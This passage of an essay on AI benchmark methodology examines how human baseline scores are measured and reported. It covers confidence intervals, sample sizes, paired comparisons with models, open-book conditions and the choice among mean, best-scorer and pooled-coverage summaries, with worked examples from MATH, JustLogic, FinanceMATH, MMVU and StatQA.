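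With only 42 puzzles, apparent patterns can also arise by chance. People solved 56 percent of the two-step puzzles and 83 percent of the seven-step ones, but each figure comes from just 18 answers, and the intervals are about 34 to 75 percent and 61 to 94 percent. Chen and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion about whether people do better when the reasoning is longer.

They still think a careful enough reasoner could score 100 percent, because each puzzle has one answer that follows from logic. Like the argument for a 100 percent ceiling on MATH, this argument is about the puzzles and doesn't depend on anyone's score. It is therefore consistent with the view that a small sample sets no ceiling, which is only about what the human scores can prove.

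### The interval around one score

Chen and colleagues used the Wilson interval, a 95 percent interval for a proportion that behaves well when the sample is small or the score is near 0 or 100 percent. Let *p* be the share of items a person got right, *n* the number of items and *z* the constant 1.96, which corresponds to 95 percent. Then:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

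The interval is the centre plus or minus the margin. For the two MATH students who each got 18 out of 20, *p* is 0.9 and *n* is 20. The centre is 0.836 and the margin is 0.137, so the interval is 69.9 to 97.2 percent. The centre is below 0.9 because the true score has much more room to be lower than to be higher.

The same calculation for all of the scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' study, and for a perfect score that nobody got, gives:

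| Correct out of 20 | Percent | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 22 to 61 |
| 13 | 65 | 43 to 82 |
| 14 | 70 | 48 to 85 |
| 15 | 75 | 53 to 89 |
| 18 | 90 | 70 to 97 |
| 20 | 100 | 84 to 100 |

The intervals for the gold medallist and the participant who dislikes mathematics don't overlap, so 20 problems were enough to show that the medallist is better. But 20 is too few to confidently rank the five students who scored between 65 and 90 percent.

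The last row matters most for the ceiling. Even if the medallist had made no arithmetic slips, the interval would have started at 84 percent, so no result on 20 problems could have shown, at this level of confidence, that a person's true score was higher.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent measurements follows a bell-shaped normal curve. For 18 out of 20, this formula gives 77 to 103 percent, although no score can exceed 100 percent. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100 to 100 percent, which would mean that 20 problems left no uncertainty.

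The formula works poorly for a perfect score because it estimates the spread from the observed score, which gives a spread of zero. The Wilson interval contains every possible true score that would make the observed result reasonably likely, given the spread that true score would produce.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives a real example of both faults, in intervals for models on a benchmark that also had 20 questions. The paper then simulates 80,000 small evaluations with known true scores and counts how often each kind of interval contains the true score. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed answers, also did badly. It gives a perfect score an interval of zero width,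 because every resample of 20 correct answers contains 20 correct answers.

Suppose someone whose true score is 90 percent answers 20 problems on a student test like MATH's. The textbook interval will contain the true score about 88 percent of the time, and the Wilson interval about 96 percent. Most of the textbook interval's failures come from perfect scores, which this person gets 12 percent of the time.

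Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating all true scores as equally likely and updates on the answers. For 18 out of 20, both intervals are about 70 to 97 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook formula, but for evaluations with many questions. That formula is fine for a model that has answered all 5,000 MATH test problems, but not for a person who has answered 20.

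### Which people and which items

Each of these intervals describes one person, but a baseline is usually meant to describe a group, such as university students. The question is then how much the mean would have changed if the researchers had recruited different students.

The six MATH scores have a mean of 71.7 percent and a standard deviation, which measures their spread around the mean, of 18.6 points. Dividing 18.6 by the square root of six gives a standard error of 7.6 points, the typical error in a mean estimated from six students. Six scores also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95 percent confidence interval requires a multiplier of 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 71.7 plus or minus 19.5, or roughly 52 to 91 percent.

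The six students gave 120 answers, of which 86 were right. Pooling the answers gives a Wilson interval of 63 to 79 percent, but this makes the estimate look much more precise than it is, because it treats each answer as though it came from a different person. Answers from the same student are not independent, since someone who has just solved 17 problems is more likely than average to solve the next one.

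Researchers who collect opinions from human raters have the same problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared statistical methods that track each rater's behaviour across items with one that doesn't. Tracking this made differences between models look less certain and raised the number of raters needed. The best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

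Treating answers as independent matters less in JustLogic. A Wilson interval for all 126 answers runs from 64.7 to 80.0 percent, and resampling whole participants gives 64.3 to 81.7 percent. The 18 participants' scores had a standard deviation of 19.5 points, but chance alone would produce about 17 points if they were all equally good and each answered seven puzzles. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much people differ in their ability to solve these puzzles.

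Even 52 to 91 percent is too narrow for MATH, because it takes the 20 problems as given. Another 20 might have been easier or harder for everyone. When all participants answer the same items, statisticians split the error in the mean into three parts:

variance of the mean = person variance ÷ people + item variance ÷ items + residual variance ÷ (people × items)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Person variance measures how much people differ in ability, and item variance measures how much items differ in difficulty. The residual is the remaining variance, from causes such as a careless mistake or a geometry problem that happens to suit one student.

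Hendrycks and colleagues published the students' totals but not which problems each student solved, so the item variance is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that the person variance is 0.03, the item variance 0.06 and the residual variance 0.11. These values add up to 0.20, about the variance of answers that are correct 71.7 percent of the time, and they reproduce the observed spread between the students. The split between item and residual variance is a guess.

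| Students | Problems, the same for all | Standard error, in points | 95 percent margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 9.4 | 18.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| 600 | 20 | 5.5 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 200 | 7.3 | 14.4 |
| 60 | 200 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

The margins are 1.96 standard errors, so they are too small in the rows with six students.

Going from six students to 60 reduces the margin of error a good deal. Going from 60 to 600 takes ten times the work and removes less than one point, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the choice of problems. Even testing every student in the world would leave a margin of 10.7 points. The fourth row has the opposite weakness, with enough problems (200) to represent MATH well but only six students.

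Researchers face the same limit when they run a model several times on a fixed set of questions. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but the questions stay the same. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the model's average score by a third, and asking it six times cuts it by five ninths, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds.

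*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of programming problems, between 59 and 95 percent of the variance came from differences between problems, depending on the model. Repeated runs can't reduce that part of the variance.

Adding items isn't always the best way to reduce error, though. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) looked at benchmarks in which one language model grades the work of others. Some judges consistently favour some systems, and the error this causes shrinks only with more judges, no matter how many items are added. For a human baseline, it is likewise worth finding out which source of error is largest before spending money to reduce another.

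### Comparing people with a model

A human baseline allows a much better comparison with models when both have answered the same items. If a sample of 20 problems happens to be easy, it is easy for the model too, so much of the luck cancels out. Kang and colleagues also recommend using the same answer options and scoring. In their study of image questions, people's accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower with the original two to five options than with only two.

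The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the scores rise and fall together from question to question. In Miller's example, with a correlation of 0.5, using the same questions for both reduces the variance of the difference by a third. This usually requires no extra testing of the model, because it has already answered those questions.

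A paired test compares results item by item. Suppose a student solves 14 of 20 problems and a model solves the same 14 plus four more. The 16 problems on which they agree, 14 that both solved and two that neither did, don't help decide which is better. That leaves four problems, all solved only by the model. If the two were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and four tosses would all land the same way 12.5 percent of the time. By convention, a difference is statistically significant only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time, so the difference between 90 and 70 percent is not significant here.

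If a student and a model answer the same 20 problems, their scores must differ by at least 30 points, or six problems, to be significantly different under the exact McNemar test. Six is enough if the higher scorer solved every problem on which their results differed, because six results in the same direction would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The required gap is larger if the lower scorer solved any problems that the higher scorer missed.

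Comparing people with many models requires another precaution. If ten models were all exactly as good as people, and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one model looked significantly different at the 5 percent level. The Holm correction deals with this by ordering the results from least to most likely under chance and setting stricter thresholds. With ten comparisons, the first result must have a probability below 0.5 percent, the second below 5/9 of a percent, and so on until a result misses its threshold.

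Chen and colleagues used the McNemar test and the Holm correction to compare models with each other. OpenAI's o1, which they tested on only 70 puzzles, scored 72.9 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 87.1 percent on the same puzzles. That 14-point gap wasn't significant after the correction. When they compared 55 pairs of models on all the puzzles both models in a pair had answered, 35 differences were significant, but only 15 were when they compared the same pairs on the 70 puzzles.

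The May 2025 version of the JustLogic paper claimed that most of the leading models did significantly worse than the average person, but the human average comes from only 42 puzzles. Two of those models, GPT-4o with 65.6 percent and o1 with 72.9, scored inside the interval of 64.7 to 80.0 percent around that average, so we can't conclude from these scores that they are worse than people, though they may well be.

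#### The two-point lead on ReClor

Yu and colleagues reported that RoBERTa, a language model, outscored graduate students on ReClor. RoBERTa scored 65.1 percent on all 1,000 test questions, while the students scored 63.0 percent on a total of only 100 of those questions.

A Wilson interval for 63 out of 100 is 53 to 72 percent. The model's lead is 2.1 points, with a margin of error of about 10 if we treat the two scores as independent, so the true difference could be from 8 points in the students' favour to 12 in the model's. This margin ignores differences between the students. If they varied as much as the six MATH students seem to have, it would be about 14 points. Either way, the result doesn't show that the model was better.

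Yu and colleagues could have improved the comparison without testing anyone else by looking up RoBERTa's answers to the 100 questions the students saw. If those questions were harder than the rest, the model's score on them would have been lower too.

The results by question type are more informative. On the questions that models could answer from the options alone, RoBERTa scored 78.9 percent and the students 57.1. On the rest, RoBERTa scored 54.3 and the students 67.2. RoBERTa's 22-point lead on the first type is larger than the margin of error of about 15 points. Its 13-point deficit on the second is about the same size as the margin of error there, and would be within that margin if the students' scores varied much. So even this small study gives decent evidence that RoBERTa benefited from clues in the options, but almost none about who was better overall.

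Detecting a difference as small as two points takes a large test. Miller's formula for the number of questions in a paired comparison is:

questions = 7.85 × variance of the paired differences ÷ (difference to detect)²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With a variance of one ninth, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. Detecting a difference of 2.1 points takes nearly 2,000, about twice as many as the ReClor test set contains. Both figures are based on the optimistic assumption that there is no randomness in the answers, and neither accounts for the choice of students.

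### How many people and items would be enough

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) advised researchers to calculate the sample size before collecting human evaluations, and warned that they would probably need more people and items than usual. The variances assumed for MATH can be used to calculate the sample size for a baseline with a five-point margin of error at 95 percent confidence.

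A margin of error of five points requires a standard error of about 2.55 points. If all the students answer the same problems, 88 students and 200 problems would achieve this. At MATH's three minutes a problem, each student would work for ten hours, for a total of 880 hours. A study with fewer than 47 students or fewer than 93 problems could not achieve this margin, however large the other number was.

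There is a far cheaper way. Each student can get a different random set of problems, as in ReClor. The formula becomes:

variance of the mean = person variance ÷ people + (item variance + residual variance) ÷ (people × items each)

When each new student answers new problems, recruiting more students reduces both kinds of error. Sixty students answering 20 different problems each would cover 1,200 problems in 60 hours and give a margin of just under five points. At the $24 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, this would cost about $1,440, compared with about $21,000 for the design in which everyone answers the same 200 problems.

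| | Same problems for everyone | Different problems for each student |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 88 | 60 |
| Problems per student | 200 | 20 |
| Different problems covered | 200 | 1,200 |
| Total hours | 880 | 60 |
| Margin, in points | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Giving students different problems makes it harder to tell which of them is better. This matters for a claim about a gold medallist but not for a group average. A model can still be compared with the students on the same problems, because it can answer all 1,200. The six sets in JustLogic are a compromise between giving every student the same problems and giving each student different ones.

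Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, found a similar trade-off when they simulated studies with between 100 and 50,000 items and up to 500 raters per item. Their data came from subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. Adding items generally helped more than adding raters when the aim was to check how often a model matched the majority's opinion, but capturing the range of opinion required more raters. About 1,000 ratings in total could give reproducible results if researchers divided them well between items and raters, while a larger study could give unreliable results if they divided them badly.

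The number of students needed, 60, depends on how much their abilities differ. A more narrowly defined group would usually require fewer, because its members' scores are more similar. If the spread in ability were about nine points instead of 17, 27 students with 20 problems each would be enough. Even 27 olympiad gold medallists may be impossible to recruit, and research mathematicians would cost much more per hour. But $1,440 is not much for a benchmark that thousands of people will use, so the expense is a poor excuse for testing only six ordinary students.

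These calculations do not correct for bias in a study. The May 2025 version of the JustLogic paper suggests that people's real ability may be above 73.0 percent, because some participants finished suspiciously quickly and may have skimmed the longer puzzles. A larger sample of people who skimmed would give a more precise estimate, but it would still measure how well people do when they skim. The calculations also assume that researchers draw people at random from the group they want to describe, and six students at a single university are unlikely to be a random sample of any larger group.

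Even a precisely measured average isn't a ceiling. Kang and colleagues had 153 participants and 960 items, and they still call their best viewing condition "a standardized reference, not a human ceiling". Each model they tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most people in that condition got wrong. Many of these items had small details in large images, which people may have been unable to make out on a fixed-size screen. On one benchmark of this kind, people scored 60.6 percent in the study, while the benchmark's paper had reported a human score of 98.95 percent. The published score comes from the full benchmark in its original format, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of items can't explain a gap of 38 points.

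### When a rough comparison is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they offered the student scores as a rough comparison and didn't need a margin of five points. The best model they tested solved 6.9 percent of the problems, and the mean student was about 65 points ahead. The interval for the mean starts at 52 percent, and even the weakest student's interval starts at 22 percent. More students and problems would have made the numbers more precise without changing the conclusion that people were far better than models.

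This is a good reply, and it applies to many new benchmarks. Detecting a 65-point difference doesn't require a sample large enough to detect a two-point one. Researchers can reasonably spend their money on better items instead of more participants, provided that people and models worked under conditions similar enough for a meaningful comparison.

But this argument supports only a claim about who is ahead, and only while the gap is larger than the error. It doesn't justify drawing a line at 90 percent and labelling it the human baseline, or reporting a ratio such as 109 percent of human performance. It also doesn't establish a ceiling, since a sample can show that people score far above 6.9 percent without showing how high they could score.

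The gap also shrinks as models improve. By June 2022 the best model score on MATH had reached 50 percent, just below the 52 to 91 percent interval for the average student. From then until a model scored above 91, the six students' results couldn't show whether the best model or the average student was better at MATH.

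## What open-book conditions measure

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers give less qualified people books or the internet and present the result as an expert score. For example, the college seniors who answered MMMU's questions had their textbooks and are listed as experts in its results table. Whether books can replace expertise depends on why people get questions wrong.

One question in FinanceMATH, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) first released as *KnowledgeMATH*, is to calculate a country's gross domestic product from its consumption, investment, government spending, exports and imports. The correct answer is $29.8 trillion. The language model Llama-3-70B made two mistakes. It subtracted the wear and tear on capital from investment, although GDP counts investment before that deduction, and it added up its own figures wrongly, getting 28.9 instead of 27.9. Consulting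 an economics textbook would have corrected the first mistake but not the second.

A solver who uses the wrong definition is missing knowledge, and open-book access can supply the fact, definition or formula they lack. It helps much less with faulty reasoning, such as adding four numbers wrongly, where the solver has everything the question requires but misuses it. A worked example may still show someone a better method. The gold medallist in the MATH study lost both points to arithmetic slips, so open-book access would probably not have raised that score. JustLogic's puzzles state all their premises, so solvers have nothing to look up.

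An open-book score also partly measures skill at searching, because people have to find the knowledge they lack. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about Korea, each of which takes at least four linked steps or has at least four conditions to satisfy. All the evidence is on public web pages, but people with ordinary search engines and a time limit answered only 9 of 60 questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the same 60.

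### Second attempts at the same questions

The FinanceMATH study tested two experts, who held the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, and two non-experts. They first had three hours to answer 50 questions closed-book, or 3.6 minutes a question. Then they went back to the same questions with textbooks and the internet. The researchers paid a bonus for each correct answer.

| Participant | Closed-book, percent | Open-book, percent | Net errors corrected |
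|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 76 | 94 | 9 of 12 |
| Expert | 70 | 90 | 10 of 15 |
| Non-expert | 54 | 86 | 16 of 23 |
| Non-expert | 62 | 82 | 10 of 19 |

With internet access, the experts' average rose from 73 to 92 percent and the non-experts' from 58 to 84, so the gap between them shrank from 15 points to 8. The experts corrected 70 percent of their errors and the non-experts 62 percent, so the non-experts gained more points only because they had more errors to correct. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the internet made up for about half of the missing expertise.

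According to Zhao and colleagues, the participants used the internet and textbooks "to correct their initial errors". They may have looked over all 50 answers and changed the ones they doubted, or the researchers may have told them which answers were wrong. If they were told, the open-book scores are inflated, because people taking an ordinary open-book test don't get their mistakes pointed out.

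One non-expert's scores fit the less favourable reading. This person started with 27 correct answers, corrected 16 errors and finished with 43, without changing any correct answer to a wrong one. Someone who rechecks 50 answers without knowing which are wrong will often change a correct one. A careful person could avoid this, though, so the scores aren't conclusive.

The difference could be large. If the participants had doubted only two thirds of their wrong answers and corrected those at the same rate as in the study, the experts would have averaged about 86 percent instead of 92, and the non-experts about 75 instead of 84.

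The paper also gives no time limit for the open-book round. This matters even if nobody pointed out the mistakes, because a second attempt helps people even without books. They can finish a calculation they had to rush, or notice that they misread a question. To separate the effect of extra time from that of the books, the study would have needed another group with the same extra time but no reference material.

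#### A study that withheld the results

Some of the same researchers were more careful in *MMVU* (2025), the benchmark of expert-level questions about videos. Zhao and colleagues tested three graduate students, in biology, anaesthesiology and East Asian literature, and two of the paper's authors. All of them answered the same 120 questions in three phases:

1. In the closed-book phase, they had 3.5 hours and no outside resources.
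2. In the open-book phase, they had four hours to review any answers they felt unsure about, using the internet and textbooks. The researchers did not tell them which answers were correct.
3. In the final phase, they had to revise every wrong answer, using online resources and the background knowledge that the question writers had recorded.

| Discipline (30 questions each) | Closed-book | Open-book | Final phase |
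|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 54.7 | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| Healthcare | 42.7 | 84.7 | 93.3 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 44.7 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Engineering | 56.7 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| All | 49.7 | 86.8 | 95.3 |

The paper lists five participants but attributes the closed-book average to four. The percentages fit 150 answers per discipline, the number five people would give, so "four" is probably a slip.

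The average rose by 37 points between the first two phases, so people can improve a great deal without being told where they went wrong. This makes the gains in the FinanceMATH study more believable. But the open-book phase was a second attempt, and the closed-book phase was very rushed. The benchmark's videos average 51 seconds, so watching 120 of them once takes about an hour and 40 minutes, which would leave less than a minute per question for everything else. Some of the 37 points may come from watching the videos again.

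The questions also suited this kind of search, because people with textbooks and the internet could consult the same sort of sources that the questions came from. The question writers started from textbook concepts and linked each concept a solver needs to its Wikipedia page.

The two authors who took the test may also have seen some of the 120 questions and their answers before, since nine authors wrote questions and authors helped check other people's. The paper does not identify the two or mention leaving out questions they had worked on. Even if they remembered no answers, they knew how the questions were designed, for example that the wrong options were meant to reflect common misconceptions.

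The low closed-book average suggests that the authors didn't remember many answers. Even if both authors had scored 100 percent on the open-book test, the other three participants would still have averaged 78 percent, which limits how much the authors can have raised the open-book average.

The paper's description of the 86.8 percent as an expert score is harder to defend. The benchmark covers 27 subjects, and a literature student answering a question about electrical engineering isn't an expert, even with internet access. The score measures how well a few well-educated people can do when they may look things up and have up to seven and a half hours in total.

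The final phase shows how much it helps to know which answers are wrong. After the open-book phase, 79 of the 600 answers were still incorrect, and people then corrected 51 of them. About 62 percent of the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice with five options. Someone who knows that their first choice was wrong has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly from the other four. If the 79 answers had the usual share of multiple-choice questions, guessing alone would have corrected about 12. The final score of 95.3 percent is therefore useful evidence that most of the questions can be answered, but a poor measure of how well people answer them.

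### Whether training still matters

*Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* introduced StatQA, a benchmark about choosing statistical methods. The solver sees a description of a data table and a question, such as whether a library's loans of electronic media are linearly related to its number of new members. The solver must select the right columns and every method that applies, and a missing or extra method makes the whole answer wrong.

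The human study used 117 questions and six postgraduates, three in statistics and three in other technical subjects. Each person answered one block of questions closed-book and then a different block open-book, so nobody attempted the same question twice. In the open-book round, they couldn't search freely but had a prepared sheet explaining when each method applies. The published percentages are consistent with 116 answers per group in each round, or about 39 per person, so each group seems to have divided the questions among its members.

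The researchers also gave GPT-4o the same kind of information. The table shows its scores with one worked example in the prompt, on the larger set of 1,163 questions from which the human sample came:

| | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| People without statistics training | 18.1 | 34.5 |
| People with statistics training | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 64.8 |

Here the gap between trained and untrained people grew from 5 points to 19, whereas in the FinanceMATH study it shrank. The results by question type suggest a reason. With the sheet, untrained people correctly answered 22 of 26 questions that asked them to describe data, such as by finding an average. They answered none of the 26 questions on whether two categories are independent correctly, while trained people got 6 right. On questions about comparing variances, untrained people got 2 of 24 right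 and trained people got 9.

People's most common error was to mistake one type of statistical task for another, and a sheet that explains each method is little help to someone reading about the wrong one. Financial questions, by contrast, often include the name of the concept needed to answer them. One FinanceMATH question asks how a company's liabilities would change under the "proportionate consolidation method", and a non-expert can type that phrase into a search engine. Training may matter more when the solver has to work out what to look up.

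This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap in the StatQA study widened by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 16 even assuming every answer is independent. The narrowing in the FinanceMATH study depends on seven answers out of 100 per group. Neither study can reliably show whether open material makes training more or less important.

The StatQA scores may also have risen for reasons other than better knowledge of statistics. Everyone did the closed-book round first, so they had more practice by the open-book round. The sheet may also have helped people see what the answer key expected. For the question about library loans, the key requires three correlation coefficients, and a statistician who named only the most familiar one would get no credit.

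In both studies, untrained people with reference material did better than trained people without it, by 84 percent to 73 in finance and 34.5 to 23.3 in statistics. Trained people with the same material did better still. Working experts have reference material too, and the students in these studies did not match experts who had it. Comparing students who have it with experts who don't can therefore make the students look like better substitutes than they are.

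### What research on exams adds

Teachers have compared open-book and closed-book tests for decades. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) review this work and find mixed results. One systematic review by Durning and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher in closed-book exams, especially when students had prepared more for them. Students who expect to have their books may study less.

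The benchmark studies found the opposite, with much higher open-book scores. The most likely reason is that participants don't spend weeks revising for a benchmark study, so reference material can only help them, apart from the time it takes to use. Exam results are therefore a poor guide to how many points books will add to a human baseline.

In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, students scored higher with their books at first, but the advantage had disappeared by a later test. The books had raised their scores without giving them more lasting knowledge. An open-book baseline likewise describes a person together with their sources, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of what the person knows.

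Exam writers learned to set open-book questions that require students to apply knowledge instead of copying it out. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example, in which people and models predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts got only about 20 percent right. Background notes written by other experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average, because the notes could describe earlier findings but not the result.

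According to Peh and colleagues, a study of a mathematical reasoning test found that a calculator's effect varied from question to question. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, now sorts its mathematics questions by whether a calculator is irrelevant, optional or necessary.

Benchmark authors could also mark each item by whether a solver is likely to need to look something up, and report human scores separately for each group. If open-book access raised scores only on the items that need outside facts, it would be supplying missing knowledge. If scores rose just as much on the other items, the extra time or the second attempt would be the more likely cause.

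### A fair comparison with models

People and models need the same help for their scores to be comparable. On StatQA, trained people with the sheet scored 53.5 percent, which is better than GPT-4o did without the information. Anyone who compared only those two scores would have concluded that people were better, but GPT-4o was 11 points ahead when both had the information.

FinanceMATH compares the experts' open-book score of 92 percent with GPT-4o's 60.9 percent, although GPT-4o had no reference material. The gap is 31 points, but it would be only 12 with the experts' closed-book score of 73 percent. A later passage in the paper mistakenly calls the 92 percent a closed-book score.

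Zhao and colleagues did test two other models with definitions of the financial terms each question required. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 47.5 to 54.5 percent and Llama-3-70B from 31.5 to 37.5. These gains of 7 and 6 points are much smaller than the experts' 19 or the non-experts' 26. But the people had the whole internet and another attempt, while the models had a few definitions, so the results don't show that people are better at using the same material. Definitions also wouldn't correct calculation errors, which made up 19 of a sample of 50 Llama-3-70B errors.

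Researchers can closely match the material people see to what AI systems receive. *EMemBench* (2026) tests whether people and AI agents remember what happened in a game they played. In its open-book round, people could read the same record of the game that the agents had, with no hidden information from the game's software. For benchmarks with small visual details, Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom in or view the image at full resolution. Otherwise, authors should say that the display limited the human score.

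Calculation tools matter too. GPT-4o scored 67.0 percent on FinanceMATH when it wrote a program for a computer to run, and 60.9 percent when it worked in words. The fair human comparison for the higher score is a person with a calculator or spreadsheet. The study's closed-book rules exclude textbooks and the internet but don't mention calculators.

Researchers also need to set and publish a time limit, because looking things up is slow. *Needle in the Web* (2025), a benchmark of searches for particular web pages, gave experts 15 minutes per query and counted unfinished searches as failures. Readers can see that the score is for 15-minute searches and that a longer limit might raise it.

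Participants shouldn't have help from AI in a study that compares them with it. As Peh and colleagues point out, a book supplies facts and a calculator does sums, but an AI assistant can often do the whole task. If a participant pastes in the question and copies the reply, the researchers end up counting a model's score as a human one. A rule that allows "the internet" is no longer precise enough, because search engines may put an AI-written answer above the results. Researchers have to say which tools they forbid and, preferably, record which ones participants use.

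A complete ban on AI tools isn't always sensible. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well people and AI systems choose and interpret experiments. It gave human experts the same computing power, time and AI model for writing code as the systems it tested, so differences in programming speed did not decide the outcome. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, which were the skills being compared.

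Finally, each score should come from a fresh attempt. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag and colleagues showed experts the background notes only when they answered the same questions again, and *EMemBench* also used the same questions twice. A model can answer a question with reference material unaffected by its earlier attempt, but a person remembers the question and may have been thinking about it since.

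The FinanceMATH study could have avoided this with the same four people and 50 questions. One expert would answer the first 25 questions closed-book and the other 25 open-book, and the other expert would do the reverse. The non-experts would split the questions the same way. One person in each pair would start with the open-book half, so that practice didn't always favour the same condition. Every question would then have closed-book and open-book answers from both kinds of participant, and nobody would see a question twice. Each score would rest on half as many answers unless the researchers doubled the number of questions.

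## Average, best scorer, or anyone who solved it

Once people have answered the questions, researchers have to turn the answers into a single number. There are four common ways to do this:

- The mean is the total of everyone's scores divided by the number of people.
- The median is the middle person's score, or the halfway point between the two middle scores.
- The best individual score is that of whoever did best.
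- Pooled coverage is the share of items that at least one person solved.

The six MATH students had a mean score of 71.7 percent, a median of 72.5 and a best score of 90. The share of problems that at least one student solved was between 90 and 100 percent, depending on whether anyone solved the problems that the top scorers missed. A model that scored 80 percent would be above the human baseline if the baseline were the mean or median, but below it if the baseline were the best score or the share solved by anyone.

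The mean predicts how well another person from the same group would do. The median is similar but less sensitive to one unusual participant. If the student who dislikes mathematics had given up and scored zero, the mean would have fallen to 65 percent and the median wouldn't have changed. The best score shows what one person managed on one occasion. Pooled coverage is the share of items that at least one person in the group solved, and it can reach 100 percent even if nobody scores above 50 percent.

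### The best of several people

The best score in a group is partly luck. Suppose six equally able people each solve 80 percent of problems in the long run and take a 20-problem test. On average, each will solve 16. The chance that a given person solves 17 or fewer is 79.4 percent, but the chance that all six do is 0.794 to the sixth power, or 25 percent. So three times out of four, somebody solves at least 18. The same calculation for every possible score gives an expected best score of 18.1, or about 91 percent.

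This is 11 points higher than the ability of anyone in the group. On a second test with new problems, the top scorer could expect to solve 16 again.

Testing more people makes the best score a less accurate ceiling. With 60 people of the same ability instead of six, the expected best score rises to 19.5 out of 20. Longer tests help because luck evens out over more problems. If the original six people answered 100 problems each, the expected best score would be about 85 percent.

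The MATH students clearly differed in ability, and the gold medallist's score of 18 was probably due much more to skill than to luck. Luck is harder to rule out for JustLogic's four perfect scorers, because each answered only seven puzzles. Researchers who want to know how well the best people do could identify them with one test and use their scores on a second.

### Counting an item as solved if anyone solved it

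Pooled coverage, the share of questions that at least one person answers correctly, can only rise as more people take part. On a multiple-choice test, it rises even if everyone guesses. Someone guessing among four options has a 75 percent chance of missing any given question. The chance that ten people all miss it is 0.75 to the tenth power, or 5.6 percent. Ten people guessing at random would therefore cover about 94 percent of the test, though each would score about 25 percent.

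Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *LogiQA*, used pooled coverage as a ceiling. Their benchmark has 8,678 four-option logic questions from China's civil service exam. Three postgraduates answered 500 of the test questions and averaged 86 percent. The results table also lists a "ceiling performance" of 95 percent, which counts a question as correct if any of the three got it right. (The introduction gives the ceiling as 96 percent, which is the table's figure for the Chinese version.)

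Guessing could have raised this ceiling too, because if three people guessed on every question, at least one of them would be right on 58 percent. A student who scores 86 percent by guessing whenever they don't know the answer knows about 81 percent of the answers and guesses correctly on a quarter of the other 19 percent. If all three students knew the same 81 percent, at least one would guess correctly on 58 percent of the remaining questions, bringing the pooled total to 92 percent. Lucky guesses would then account for about six of the nine points between the average and the ceiling.

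This is only an illustration, because the students probably didn't know exactly the same answers, and people who are unsure can often rule out an option or two. But their mistakes did overlap. If each student had missed a random 14 percent of the questions, all three would have missed only about 0.3 percent of them, and the pooled score would have been 99.7 percent. Instead, all three missed about 25 of the 500, or 5 percent. Those questions may be very hard, or something may be wrong with them.

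Pooled coverage also uses the answer key to select among the students' answers, which an ordinary score doesn't do. Suppose two students choose B and the third chooses C, which is correct. Pooled coverage counts the question as solved, but if the three worked together without the key, they would have to agree on an answer and might well choose B. A majority vote would be a fairer measure of what the group can do, because the group could produce it without knowing the answers.

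None of this affected the main result of Liu and colleagues, since the best model they tested scored 35 percent.

### Teams of mathematicians

Lucky guesses matter less when people have to work out an answer rather than choose from a list. But pooling still gives people several attempts at each problem. In the FrontierMath competition that Epoch AI organised, the eight teams mostly solved between 13 and 26 percent of the 23 problems and averaged 19 percent. Eight problems, or about 35 percent, were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five, or 22 percent, which was slightly better than the average team and well behind all eight teams combined.

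Even the average of 19 percent is partly a pooled score, because each team had four or five people who could share ideas. It doesn't show how well one mathematician would do alone.

There is also a reasonable argument for pooling the teams' results, because the advanced problems came from four fields and no team had an expert in all four. A team that failed a topology problem may have had no topologist, while a model trained on text from every field doesn't have that gap. But where several teams had the right expert, pooling gives people several chances at a problem and the model only one. Epoch AI thought the fairest figure for the competition was between the team average and the pooled score, at roughly 20 to 30 percent.

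The organisers could settle this with a different design, in which they assign each problem in advance to the people best qualified to solve it and count only their answer. People would then have the right expertise for every problem but still only one attempt.

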